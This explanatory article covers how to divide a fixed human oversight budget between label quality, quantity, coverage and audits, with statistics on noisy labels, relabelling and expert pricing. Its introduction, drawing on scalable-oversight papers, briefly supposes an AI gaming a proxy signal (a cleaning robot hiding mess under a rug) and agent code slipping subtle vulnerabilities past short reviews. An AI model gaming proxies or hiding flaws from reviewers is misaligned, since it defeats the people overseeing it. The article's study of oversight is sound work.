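# How to spend a fixed human oversight budget: label quality, quantity, coverage and audits

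## What can an oversight budget buy?

People supply the judgments that an AI model learns from in training, such as whether an answer is right or which of two summaries is better. After training, people also check how good the model has become. Both jobs take time from people who understand the task, and in fields such as medicine, law and software, they are scarce and expensive. An oversight budget is the money or time available for this work.

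Suppose a company has an AI coding agent. When asked to fix a bug or add a feature, the agent edits the code, runs some tests and submits the proposed change, called a pull request. Someone then has to judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, such as opening a security hole. The company's team of experienced programmers has a total of 1,000 hours for this work.

A *label* is any recorded judgment that people use to train or evaluate a model. It can be a class ("secure" or "insecure"), a correct answer, a score, or a choice between two outputs. An *expert label* comes from someone competent in the task, and is expensive but usually accurate. A *weak label* is cheaper and less accurate, and may come from a non-expert, a rule such as "the tests pass", or a smaller model. An *AI label* comes from an AI model instead of a person.

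The most obvious use of the budget is to collect more labels. At fifteen minutes a change, 1,000 hours yield 4,000 quick reviews. The team could instead aim for better labels by spending two hours on each change, which yields 500 reviews. It could also keep the number of labels and the care taken over each one the same, and put effort into choosing better examples. Labels have poor *coverage* when they represent only part of the range of situations the model will meet. If nearly all the labelled changes are small bug fixes, for example, the model learns little about handling login code or a database migration. Finally, the team could have another AI model label the changes and spend its own hours on *audits*, in which people check a sample of the AI labels to measure their error rate or to correct them.

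### Where the question comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) called the problem of training an AI system with limited oversight "scalable oversight". In its example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants, roughly, a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from visible dirt alone could do well by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposed stretching a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy.

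"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes the idea more precise with a variant of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does well. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, perhaps a random 10%, but its final score depends on all of them. In the version the paper describes as most interesting, the agent can ask to see the reward on whichever attempts would teach it most. In the programming example, the two-hour review corresponds to the true objective, and passing tests are an imperfect sign of success, like the floor that looks clean.

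*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argued that the more central case for scalable oversight is one where humans would understand any particular action if they investigated it for long enough, but don't have time to do that for every action. Many people have since come to picture only the supervision of an AI whose actions no human could understand. If the coding agent submits 10,000 changes, the team's 1,000 hours allow six minutes per change. A six-minute review may well miss a hidden vulnerability that a programmer would find and understand in two hours.

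Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, where a proper check would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models not far above human ability, and for those the practical limit is the time available per action. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) adopts the same cost-based reading. It gives an example close to the team's problem, where labels that reliably separate secure code from subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive.

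According to Shlegeris, oversight of a given quality can fall short because the budget yields too few labels (low throughput) or because the labels arrive too late (high latency). Latency matters if agents must wait for someone to approve risky actions. It also matters because online training, in which a model learns from its own fresh outputs, works worse with delayed labels. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput and shortens the queue, but it doesn't reduce the time each review takes.

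He also suggested that larger models may be more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. If so, the best way to train them might be to buy many fewer labels and pay much more for each. He thought people neglected this possibility.

### Prices, quantities and the last dollar

Suppose the team can buy *k* kinds of oversight. If a unit of kind *i* costs pᵢ and the team buys qᵢ units of it, the budget B is the sum of price times quantity:

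B = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

An oversight budget can be measured in dollars or hours. If a quick review takes 15 minutes, a thorough one two hours, and an audit of one AI label half an hour, a budget of 1,000 hours can cover 1,600 quick reviews, 200 thorough ones and 400 audits, since 0.25 × 1,600 + 2 × 200 + 0.5 × 400 = 1,000. Time spent choosing better examples also counts toward the budget. If a programmer needs five minutes to find a change worth reviewing, each quick review takes 20 minutes instead of 15, and a budget spent entirely on quick reviews covers 3,000 of them instead of 4,000.

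Many plans exhaust the budget. In the best one, the last dollar spent on each option buys the same improvement. If the last hour of auditing achieved more than the last hour of quick review, the team could move an hour across and come out ahead, and it should go on moving hours until the two are equal. Write V for the value of the whole plan and ΔVᵢ for the extra value from one more unit of option *i*. The rule is then

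ΔV₁/p₁ = ΔV₂/p₂ = … = ΔVₖ/pₖ

for every option that receives any money.

A hypothetical example illustrates the rule. Suppose that spending *a* hours on quick reviews of further changes and *b* hours on thorough reviews cuts the agent's rate of faulty changes by 0.4√a + 0.2√b percentage points. The square roots give both kinds of review diminishing returns.

| Hours on quick reviews | Hours on thorough reviews | Total gain (points) | Rate of gain per 100 further hours, quick | Rate of gain per 100 further hours, thorough |
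|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 14.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 200 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 500 | 13.4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 800 | 11.3 | 1.41 | 0.35 |

The total peaks at 800 hours of quick reviews and 200 hours of thorough ones, where an extra hour of either adds the same amount. Quick reviews are twice as productive at any equal number of hours, but thorough reviews still get a fifth of the time because their first hours add more than the eight-hundredth hour of quick reviews.

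The rule has limits. An option should get nothing if its first dollar buys less than the last dollar spent elsewhere, and Mallen and Belrose found budgets at which the best plan was all weak labels, all expert labels, or a mixture. The rule also assumes diminishing returns. If a model learns nothing from fifty labels and a great deal from five hundred, shifting one label at a time will mislead the team, and it has to compare whole plans.

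A team can measure how fast returns diminish. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) does so for extra votes on the same item, used to predict the judgments of a panel of annotators. In three dialogue datasets labelled for emotion, the second extra vote improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

### Training and measuring

What counts as improvement depends on whether the team is training the agent or measuring it. In training, the team wants the agent to write better code, while in measurement it wants a trustworthy number, such as the share of the agent's changes that contain a security hole, even if the agent never improves.

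For training, the team may do well to select the changes that confuse the model most. But the agent's failure rate on those changes will probably be much higher than its overall failure rate. To estimate the overall rate, the team needs a random sample, or at least one whose selection probabilities it knows and can correct for.

Training and testing also call for tasks of different difficulty. A task that the model always or never solves teaches it nothing, because common training methods compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. In early 2026, Barber and Denain of the research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task that the model never solves is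 still useful in a test, since it shows something the model can't yet do.

Labelling mistakes can also do more damage to a measurement than to training. Suppose 2% of the agent's changes contain a security hole, and the reviewers catch every hole but wrongly flag 3% of the sound changes. They will report a rate of about 5%, and reviewing more changes won't correct it. The same labels might still train a useful model if the false alarms are random, because the model then has no consistent error to learn.

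When human labels are used for measurement, dividing them equally among questions can be wasteful. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulates an analyst who has AI predictions for several questions and a limited supply of human labels to correct them. With a budget of 2,000, equal shares produced an error 36.4% higher than the ideal allocation, which gives more labels to questions where the AI predictions are harder to correct. A method that learned those difficulties as it went came within 3.4% of the ideal allocation's error. In the setting where the questions differed least, the error from equal shares was 6.4% above the ideal.

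The team can't count the same review fully towards both goals. A model tends to look better on changes it has trained on than on new ones, so the team has to spend some of the 1,000 hours reviewing changes that stay out of training.

### What labels and experts cost

Simple judgments are cheap. In a study of hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid workers on the platform Prolific £9 an hour to label 5,000 TikTok comments, at a cost of $0.083 per label. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled comments from the same pool for about $0.001 each.

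The price of AI labels varies widely, though. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of no more than $0.0025 per example for a model run on the researchers' own hardware and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, while crowd workers cost £0.41 per example with three people labelling each. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label. The strongest models can therefore cost nearly as much as a small group of crowd workers.

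List prices also mislead when some of the work is unusable, so the budget equation should use the price per usable label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only the reliable workers' answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students had a higher list price of $68.75 per 100 examples but cost less per usable example.

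Specialists can be expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The median for coding work was lower, at $60 an hour in early December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), which collects advertised rates from hiring platforms and gives $35 to $140 as typical. Pay also varies widely by platform. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median for software and IT roles ranges from $30 on one platform to $110 on another.

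In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, advertised average pay of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day. By August, the company put its payments at more than $4 million a day, spread over 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times.

A label can cost hundreds of dollars when an expert needs hours to produce it. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes at least 300 people who earned $100 an hour answering expert questions for use in OpenAI's models. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost roughly $200. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put a single reinforcement learning task at $200 to $2,000, but each task includes an automatic grader that labels every later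 attempt. Laboratories also pay for more than the expert's time. Vendors add a margin, and one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the work.

At $60 an hour, the programmers' 1,000 hours cost $60,000, or a dollar a minute. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of an AI review of a code change at $15–25, which would buy 15 to 25 minutes of a programmer's time. AI labels for judgments this complex therefore take a significant share of the budget. After Anthropic began using the system, the share of its code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A human still decides whether to approve each change.

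Computing power is the remaining cost. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide labels between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It estimates that training on one example costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003. Human labels cost $0.50 to $1.00 each in its comparison, three to five orders of magnitude more. Even AI-generated labels, at about $0.001 each, cost more than compute. A team with similar costs can leave compute out of its budget.

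But those estimates cover models of only one to eight billion parameters, and reinforcement learning at the frontier is much more expensive. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) projected 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt and $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 if each task is used five times. They concluded that laboratories should buy fewer, better tasks, though their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks and so has an interest in that conclusion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 per hard software task, which one reader thought too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

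The disagreement matters because the total cost of each example includes compute. With $2,400 of compute per task, a $2,000 task costs $4,400 in total and a $200 task costs $2,600, so a model needs to learn only 1.7 times as much from the better task to justify its price. With $10 of compute per task, it would need to learn almost ten times as much.

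## How much is a noisy label worth, and when is it worth labelling twice?

Prices determine how many labels a budget can buy, but the value of those labels depends on how often they are wrong and whether the errors are random.

### The signal in a noisy label

Suppose a quick review records +1 for a secure change and −1 for an insecure one, and is wrong with probability e. Suppose also that the mistakes are *random errors*, which don't depend on any feature of the change. Reviews of secure changes then average (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, and reviews of insecure ones average −(1 − 2e). The errors therefore multiply the gap between the two averages by 1 − 2e. With 10% error, 80% of the gap remains, and with 50% error, none does.

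To see how many extra labels make up for this, say the model is learning whether changes to login code are more often secure than insecure, and the true labels of such changes average μ, a number close to zero. An estimate of μ from m clean labels is off by about 1/√m, so the signal is μ√m times the size of the sampling error. With n noisy labels the average is only (1 − 2e)μ, while the sampling error is still about 1/√n, so the ratio is (1 − 2e)μ√n. The two sets teach equally well when

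m = n(1 − 2e)²

This m is the *effective sample size*, the number of perfectly labelled examples that would be as useful for training as the noisy set. A label with 10% error is worth 0.64 clean ones, and a label with 30% error is worth 0.16. The team's 4,000 quick reviews would be worth 2,560 clean labels at 10% error and 640 at 30%.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent of each other and equally common among secure and insecure changes. (If the two error rates differ, their sum replaces 2e.) It also assumes that the error rate is below 50%, that the training method averages over the noise instead of memorising it, and that no feature nearly settles the answer. When a feature does, n(1 − 2e)² is only a ceiling on what the noisy labels are worth. For example, if 95% of login changes really are secure, a few clean labels make the pattern obvious, and a label with 10% error is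 worth only about 0.25 clean ones.

More general proofs lead to similar scaling. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, use a bound on how many labels are enough to learn a task to a given accuracy. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) gives a bound on how many labels are too few. Suppose two candidate classifiers disagree on 1% of examples, one of them is right, and 30% of labels are wrong. With 147 labels or fewer, any method of choosing between them will be wrong at least a quarter of the time for at least one of the two possible answers. If 10% of labels are wrong, the same limit applies up to 28 labels. The ratio between those label counts is 5.2, while 1/(1 − 2e)² gives a ratio of 4.

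### Errors that more labels don't remove

*Systematic errors* recur on certain kinds of example or answer. Suppose quick reviews always miss race conditions, in which two simultaneous requests interfere with each other, and 4% of the agent's changes contain one. The reviews will wrongly pass all of those changes. A model that learns to reproduce these labels will pass them too, however many reviews it trains on, so its error rate can't fall below 4%.

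The same floor appears in measurement. The expected squared error of an estimated rate is

bias² + variance/n

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. In the earlier example, 2% of changes contained a security hole and reviewers wrongly flagged 3% of the sound ones, which gives a bias of about 2.9 percentage points. After some 55 reviews, that bias already outweighs the sampling error. The rest of the budget goes on making a wrong number more precise.

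Asking several people to label each example doesn't necessarily help. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, point out the extreme case, where everyone gets the same examples right and the same ones wrong, so a majority vote gives the same labels as one person. Voting can even increase the error rate. Suppose reviewers are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the changes but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth. A single review is then wrong 16% of the time. A vote of three is wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% if every change were equally hard. As more reviewers vote, the error rate rises towards 20%, where the majority gets every hard change wrong. Repeated labels from one AI model are especially likely to share mistakes.

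### Why returns diminish

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the number of labels n grows. Researchers often fit it with

error = a·n^(−b) + c

Here a sets the height of the curve, b sets how fast it falls, and c is the floor. The floor includes the effects of systematic labelling errors, cases where the available information doesn't determine the answer, and patterns the model is too simple to represent.

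One more label lowers the error by about ab/n^(b+1), so each label helps less than the one before. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 2^(1/b) times as many labels, which is four times as many if b is 0.5 and sixteen if b is 0.25. Random labelling errors at rate e raise a, because they have the same effect as replacing n with n(1 − 2e)². With b at 0.5 and 30% of labels wrong, the part above the floor is 2.5 times as large at every n, but more labels can still reduce it. Systematic errors raise the floor, c, which more labels can't reduce.

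*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for African-language text. A simple linear classifier was trained to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages and tweets by sentiment in 12, using from 25 labels up to the full training sets. It was scored with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. For news, 100 labels gave 72% of the full-data score on average, and 400 gave 90%. For sentiment, 400 labels gave only 78%, and in 11 of the 12 languages the score was still rising at the full training set.

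Hausa appears in both the news and sentiment tasks. Its news score was 0.736 with 100 labels, 0.837 with 400 and 0.877 with all 2,219. Each extra hundred labels added about 0.034 between 100 and 400, and about 0.002 after that. Its sentiment score rose from 0.551 with 100 labels to 0.620 with 400, and needed 14,172 to reach 0.756. According to the fitted curves, reaching 95% of the full-data score takes 427 labels for Hausa news and 5,725 for Hausa sentiment. A team that used the news result to budget for the sentiment task would badly underestimate the labels it needed, even in the same language. The sentiment estimate may also be too low, because the curve is still rising and the level at which it will flatten is uncertain.

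Vangala and colleagues also tried adding all the labels from the other languages. Those labels are correct for their own languages but can be wrong for the target language when it uses the same string of letters differently, so they act like labels with a systematic error. With only 25 news labels in the target language, the extra data raised the score by 0.20 on average. The gain fell to 0.03 at 400 labels and almost nothing at 800, and with the full training set the extra data lowered the score in 9 of 16 languages. Biased labels can be very useful when a team has few others, but the team should be ready to drop them as it collects more.

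### Three votes or three examples?

Instead of reviewing three changes once each, three programmers could review the same change and take the majority answer. The vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

If each review has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. By the effective-sample-size formula, that vote is worth (1 − 2 × 0.028)² = 0.89 clean labels. Using the three reviews on three different changes instead gives 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 clean labels. At 30% error, the vote is wrong 21.6% of the time and is worth 0.32 clean labels, compared with 0.48 for three separate changes.

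If new examples are free, labelling three of them once each is better at every error rate e than taking a majority vote of three labels on one example. Voting multiplies the signal by 1 + 2e(1 − e), which is at most 1.5, so it multiplies the value of the label by at most 1.5² = 2.25. Labelling three examples multiplies it by 3.

Examples are often not free, though. Let an unlabelled example cost r times as much as a label. An example with three votes then costs r + 3 and an example with one label costs r + 1. Writing w₃ and w₁ for what each is worth in clean labels, three votes are the better buy when

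r > (3w₁ − w₃)/(w₃ − w₁)

| Error rate of one label | Error rate of a vote of three | Value of the vote, in clean labels | Value of three examples labelled once | Three votes win once an example costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.97 | 2.43 | 9.0 labels |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.89 | 1.92 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.97 labels |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.68 labels |

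As the error rate approaches 50%, the threshold falls towards 0.6 labels but never below it. If a programmer needs five minutes to find a change and fifteen to review it, r is 0.33, and the team should review each change once no matter how noisy the reviews are. If each change instead needs an hour of software setup before review, r is 4. Three reviews per change then do about as well as one at 10% error and clearly better at 20%. When examples take even longer to prepare, three votes may be too few. With r at 10 and 30% error, nine or eleven votes are best.

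Asking two people, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same answers as a full vote of three but reduces the average number of labels per example to 2.18 at 10% error and 2.42 at 30%. The thresholds fall to 2.0 and 0.40 labels respectively.

A plain majority also treats a 3–0 vote the same as a 2–1 vote. Giving unanimous examples more weight in training raises the value of three votes from 0.09 to 0.11 clean labels at 40% error. At 20% error the gain is relatively smaller, from 0.63 to 0.66. In both cases, labelling three new examples once each is still worth more if the examples themselves cost nothing.

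Some teams need individual labels they can trust, and majority voting gets expensive when the voters are often wrong. Five votes bring the error below 1% if each voter is wrong 10% of the time, but it takes 31 votes if each is wrong 30% of the time. For this reason, *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) advises against relying on majority votes for a whole dataset. It uses them to build a small trusted set, then uses that set to test the workers.

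### What happened when researchers tried it

Majority voting counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any of the true answers. Their method takes the majority answers as a first guess and measures how often each person agrees with them. It then recomputes the answers, giving reliable people more weight, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. If all classes are equally common, a person with error rate e gets a weight of ln((1 − e)/e) on a yes-or-no question. Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and someone who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one annotator of the first kind outvotes three of the second.

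The method needs people to label the same examples. With one label per example, each label is automatically the majority label, so every labeller appears perfectly accurate. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) add in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that even with the usual three to five labels per example, the method improves too little on plain voting to persuade practitioners to use it.

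Khetan and colleagues got around the problem by checking workers against the model being trained instead of against each other. They train the model on the raw labels, compare each worker's answers with its predictions, and retrain it with less weight on workers who often disagree with it. Someone who answers at random will agree with the model less often than someone careful, as long as each has labelled enough examples and the model hasn't memorised the mistakes. They proved that above a certain level of worker quality, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times. Their experiments on image datasets, with simulated workers and with real crowdsourced labels, supported this when unlabelled images cost almost nothing.

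Earlier experiments were more favourable to repeated labelling. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared the two strategies, and Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) extended that work in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*. In the extended version, they flipped labels at random in eight public datasets, trained decision trees on the results and tested them on correct labels, repeating each experiment 50 times. When 40% of labels were wrong and an example cost three times as much as a label, five labels per example beat one on seven datasets and tied on the eighth. The formula also predicts that repeated labelling wins at those prices.

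But Ipeirotis and colleagues also found a case that contradicts the formula. On a dataset of mushrooms, again with 40% error, ten labels per example beat one even when examples were free. This was partly because the dataset had only about 8,000 examples, so single labelling ran out of new ones. The kind of model probably mattered too, because a decision tree can learn a rule for a single mislabelled mushroom, and then the noise doesn't average out.

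In 2014, Lin and colleagues tested when relabelling examples works better than labelling new ones. They first simulated workers who were wrong 45% of the time on 12 real datasets, and relabelling helped on only five. To find out why, they used artificial data with 50 features, 500 labels and workers who were wrong 25% of the time. Logistic regression and support vector machines, which draw fairly simple boundaries between classes, did best with one label per example. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with relabelling. Lin and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a model that learns who counts as a senior citizen. If the model can only choose an age threshold, a few wrong labels hardly move the threshold, and new examples near 65 are valuable. If it can divide ages into arbitrary ranges, it may create a false category around each mistake.

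The better choice also depended on the budget. When workers were wrong 25% of the time, relabelling was better until the budget reached about 60,000 labels, after which one label per example was better. When workers were wrong 45% of the time, the switch came at about 4,000. This seems to conflict with Ipeirotis and colleagues, who found relabelling more attractive once there were enough examples for the learning curve to flatten. But Ipeirotis and colleagues kept relabelling a fixed set of examples, while Lin and colleagues let both strategies add new ones. A team can't assume that a larger budget always favours the same choice.

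Relabelling works better if people choose which examples to relabel. Ipeirotis and colleagues found that choosing examples by the estimated probability that their current majority label is wrong worked much better than choosing those with the most evenly split labels. The second rule wasted its budget on a few examples, because when 40% of labels are wrong, even a clear case will have labels split about 600 to 400. It also treated examples with three matching labels as settled, though at that error rate three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, developed algorithms that choose at each step between relabelling an old example and labelling a new one.

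Most of those experiments used small models trained from scratch. According to Dorner and Hardt's summary of the literature, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found that for fine-tuned language models with realistic labelling errors, labelling more examples once worked better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly. This is a little surprising, since large neural networks can memorise noise. Perhaps a pretrained model has already learned most of what the task requires, and fine-tuning is too brief for it to memorise much. Relabelling can still be the better choice for neural networks when noise is high. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to a dataset of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important as noise increased.

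Newer methods also need fewer votes per example. In *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024) assume that a short test has measured each labeller's accuracy, and they stop collecting labels for an example once they are confident enough in the answer. In simulations with labellers between 80% and 100% accurate, their method used 15,000 labels to cover 4,517 examples with an error rate of 0.83%, while majority votes of five covered 3,000 examples with an error rate of 0.86%. The gain was smaller with labellers between 60% and 90% accurate, where the method covered 3,690 examples against 3,000.

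*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that the full underlying model can't be recovered from majority answers alone, even with unlimited data, if nobody knows how many people voted or how their mistakes arise. Training on every individual vote avoids this problem but needs a correct model of how people make mistakes. If that model is wrong, the majority vote is more robust. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) adds cases where training on majority labels eventually finds the right answer and training on the raw votes doesn't. A sensible compromise is to store every vote so that the team can try both.

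### Comparing two models

Dorner and Hardt proved that, for one common purpose, it is wrong to insist on several labels for each example in a test set. Many people do so even though they accept single labels for training, because accuracy seems to matter more in a test set. Lin and colleagues took this view for granted in 2014.

Dorner and Hardt consider two classifiers, one slightly more accurate than the other. An evaluator has a fixed budget of labels, each correct with a probability above 50%, and can collect one label each for many examples or take majority votes on fewer. The evaluator then picks the classifier that agrees with more of the test labels. For a sufficiently large budget, one label per example gives the best chance of picking the more accurate classifier. The proof covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found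 no exception for smaller ones, and Dorner and Hardt conjecture that there is none.

The reason is similar to the one for training. If the better classifier leads by ε and labels are wrong with probability e, its expected lead on the test is (1 − 2e)ε per example. Taking a majority vote of three labels per example multiplies that lead by at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many examples makes the lead √3 ≈ 1.73 times larger relative to the sampling error. Examples on which the classifiers agree don't affect the comparison, so careful labels on them are wasted, and a larger test contains more examples on which they disagree.

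For instance, suppose the programmers want to compare two AI reviewers that are 80% and 85% accurate and make mistakes independently. They have 600 quick reviews, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The better AI reviewer scores higher about 96% of the time if they review 600 changes once each, but about 88% of the time if they review 200 changes three times each.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings. It resampled human evaluations and checked how often two studies agreed on the ranking. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

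One of the theorem's conditions could easily fail in practice. The labels must not favour the worse classifier, as they might if it was trained on the same reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 10% of changes and the worse one alone is right on 6%. If reviewers are correct 70% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second, the expected scores are (0.7 − 0.3) × 10 = 4.0 and (0.9 − 0.1) × 6 = 4.8, so the worse classifier wins. Collecting more single labels makes that outcome more certain. With a majority of five votes per change, the scores become 6.7 and 5.9, and the better classifier wins.

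As in training, repeated labels can also be worthwhile when the examples themselves are expensive. They may also help when the goal is to measure a classifier's accuracy and not just rank it against others. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is 90% accurate will score about 82%, and even a perfect one will score 90%. Anyone who knows the label error rate can correct the first score by computing (0.82 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.90. Without that rate, a mediocre score could be due to either the classifier or the labels.

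### When people legitimately disagree

Dorner and Hardt assume that each example has a right answer, which is the one most people in the labelling pool would give. There is a right answer to whether a code change contains a security hole, but there may not be one to whether a comment is offensive. If 40% of people find the comment offensive, that share may be what a model should predict. One rating isn't enough to estimate it. With five raters, the estimate is typically off by 22 percentage points, and with 100 raters by 5.

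In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, simulated one ideal model and one slightly worse one, and checked how reliably a significance test of this kind could tell them apart. For many common metrics, five to ten ratings per item weren't enough. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item sometimes gave more reproducible results than spreading them over more items.

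*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, varied the total budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. It compared several metrics, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy measures only whether the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the full distributions by adding up the differences between the share of raters and the share of the model's responses in each category. For one level of difference between the models, the table shows the smallest budget that produced a statistically significant result and the number of raters per item that gave the strongest result at that budget.

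| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question with 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question with 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

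For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five, which fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. For total variation, dozens or hundreds were best. In Google's summary of the work, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also conclude that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are split between items and raters in a way that suits the metric.

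It seems right that the metric should decide the split, but the very large numbers of raters per item deserve some scepticism. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only eight comments, and in the last row of the table the test is a single tweet. Such small tests can work in the simulation because the worse model has the same amount of noise mixed into its answers on every item. A real model may be worse on sarcasm and better on slang, and eight comments are too few to show this.

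The results also depend on how one defines reliability. When it was judged by the width of the confidence interval instead of the significance test, the best number of raters for total variation was between one and eight on all five. In another set of simulations, which used the toxic comments and a budget of 2,500 ratings, the better model had the better total-variation score 86% of the time with one rater per item and 87% with 250. The simulation also gives each model as many responses per item as there are raters, so part of the benefit of adding raters may come from sampling the models more often, which is much cheaper than hiring people. Pandita and colleagues haven't tested the recommendations on newly collected human ratings, which they say they couldn't afford.

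Ratings from the same person also aren't independent of each other, because a strict rater is strict on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added this dependence to the simulations and found that statistically significant results then need larger budgets. Collecting more responses per item was still an efficient way to reach significance, particularly with metrics that use the full distribution of responses.

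Before choosing a split, a team needs to know whether its reviewers make mistakes or hold different views. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels on a small initial sample, even for a test that will later use one label per example. If the programmers disagree about which changes are secure, they can discuss the disputed ones and look for a flaw that some of them missed. If they disagree about which changes are readable, there may be nothing to correct, and the team has to decide whether it wants the majority's opinion or the range of opinions.

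## Are a few expert labels worth more than many cheap ones?

### The break-even price

The effective sample size puts cheap and expensive labels on one scale. If experts and non-experts make only random errors, at rates e_E and e_W, then one expert label is worth

((1 − 2e_E) / (1 − 2e_W))²

weak labels for training. An expert label that is right 95% of the time is worth 0.81 clean labels, and a weak label that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.16, so the expert label is worth about five weak ones. That multiple is the break-even price. If an expert label costs less than five times as much as a weak one, the team should buy expert labels, and otherwise it should buy weak ones.

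The multiple depends heavily on the weak labeller's accuracy. It is 20 when weak labels are 60% accurate, 2.3 at 80% and 1.3 at 90%. Improving an already accurate expert matters much less. With weak labels at 70% accuracy, raising the expert's accuracy from 95% to 99% increases the multiple only from 5.1 to 6.0.

Suppose the programmers' 15-minute reviews are right 70% of the time and their two-hour reviews 95% of the time. If we count only review time, quick reviews are the better use of the budget, because a thorough review takes eight times as long, which is above the break-even ratio. But someone also has to find and prepare each change, which takes equally long for both kinds of review. If this preparation takes more than about 11 minutes, thorough reviews are the better use. With an hour of software setup per change, a thorough review takes only 2.4 times as long in total as a quick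 one.

At these accuracies, an expert label is worth at least five weak ones. It is worth about 13 when a feature nearly determines the answer, such as when 95% of login changes are secure.

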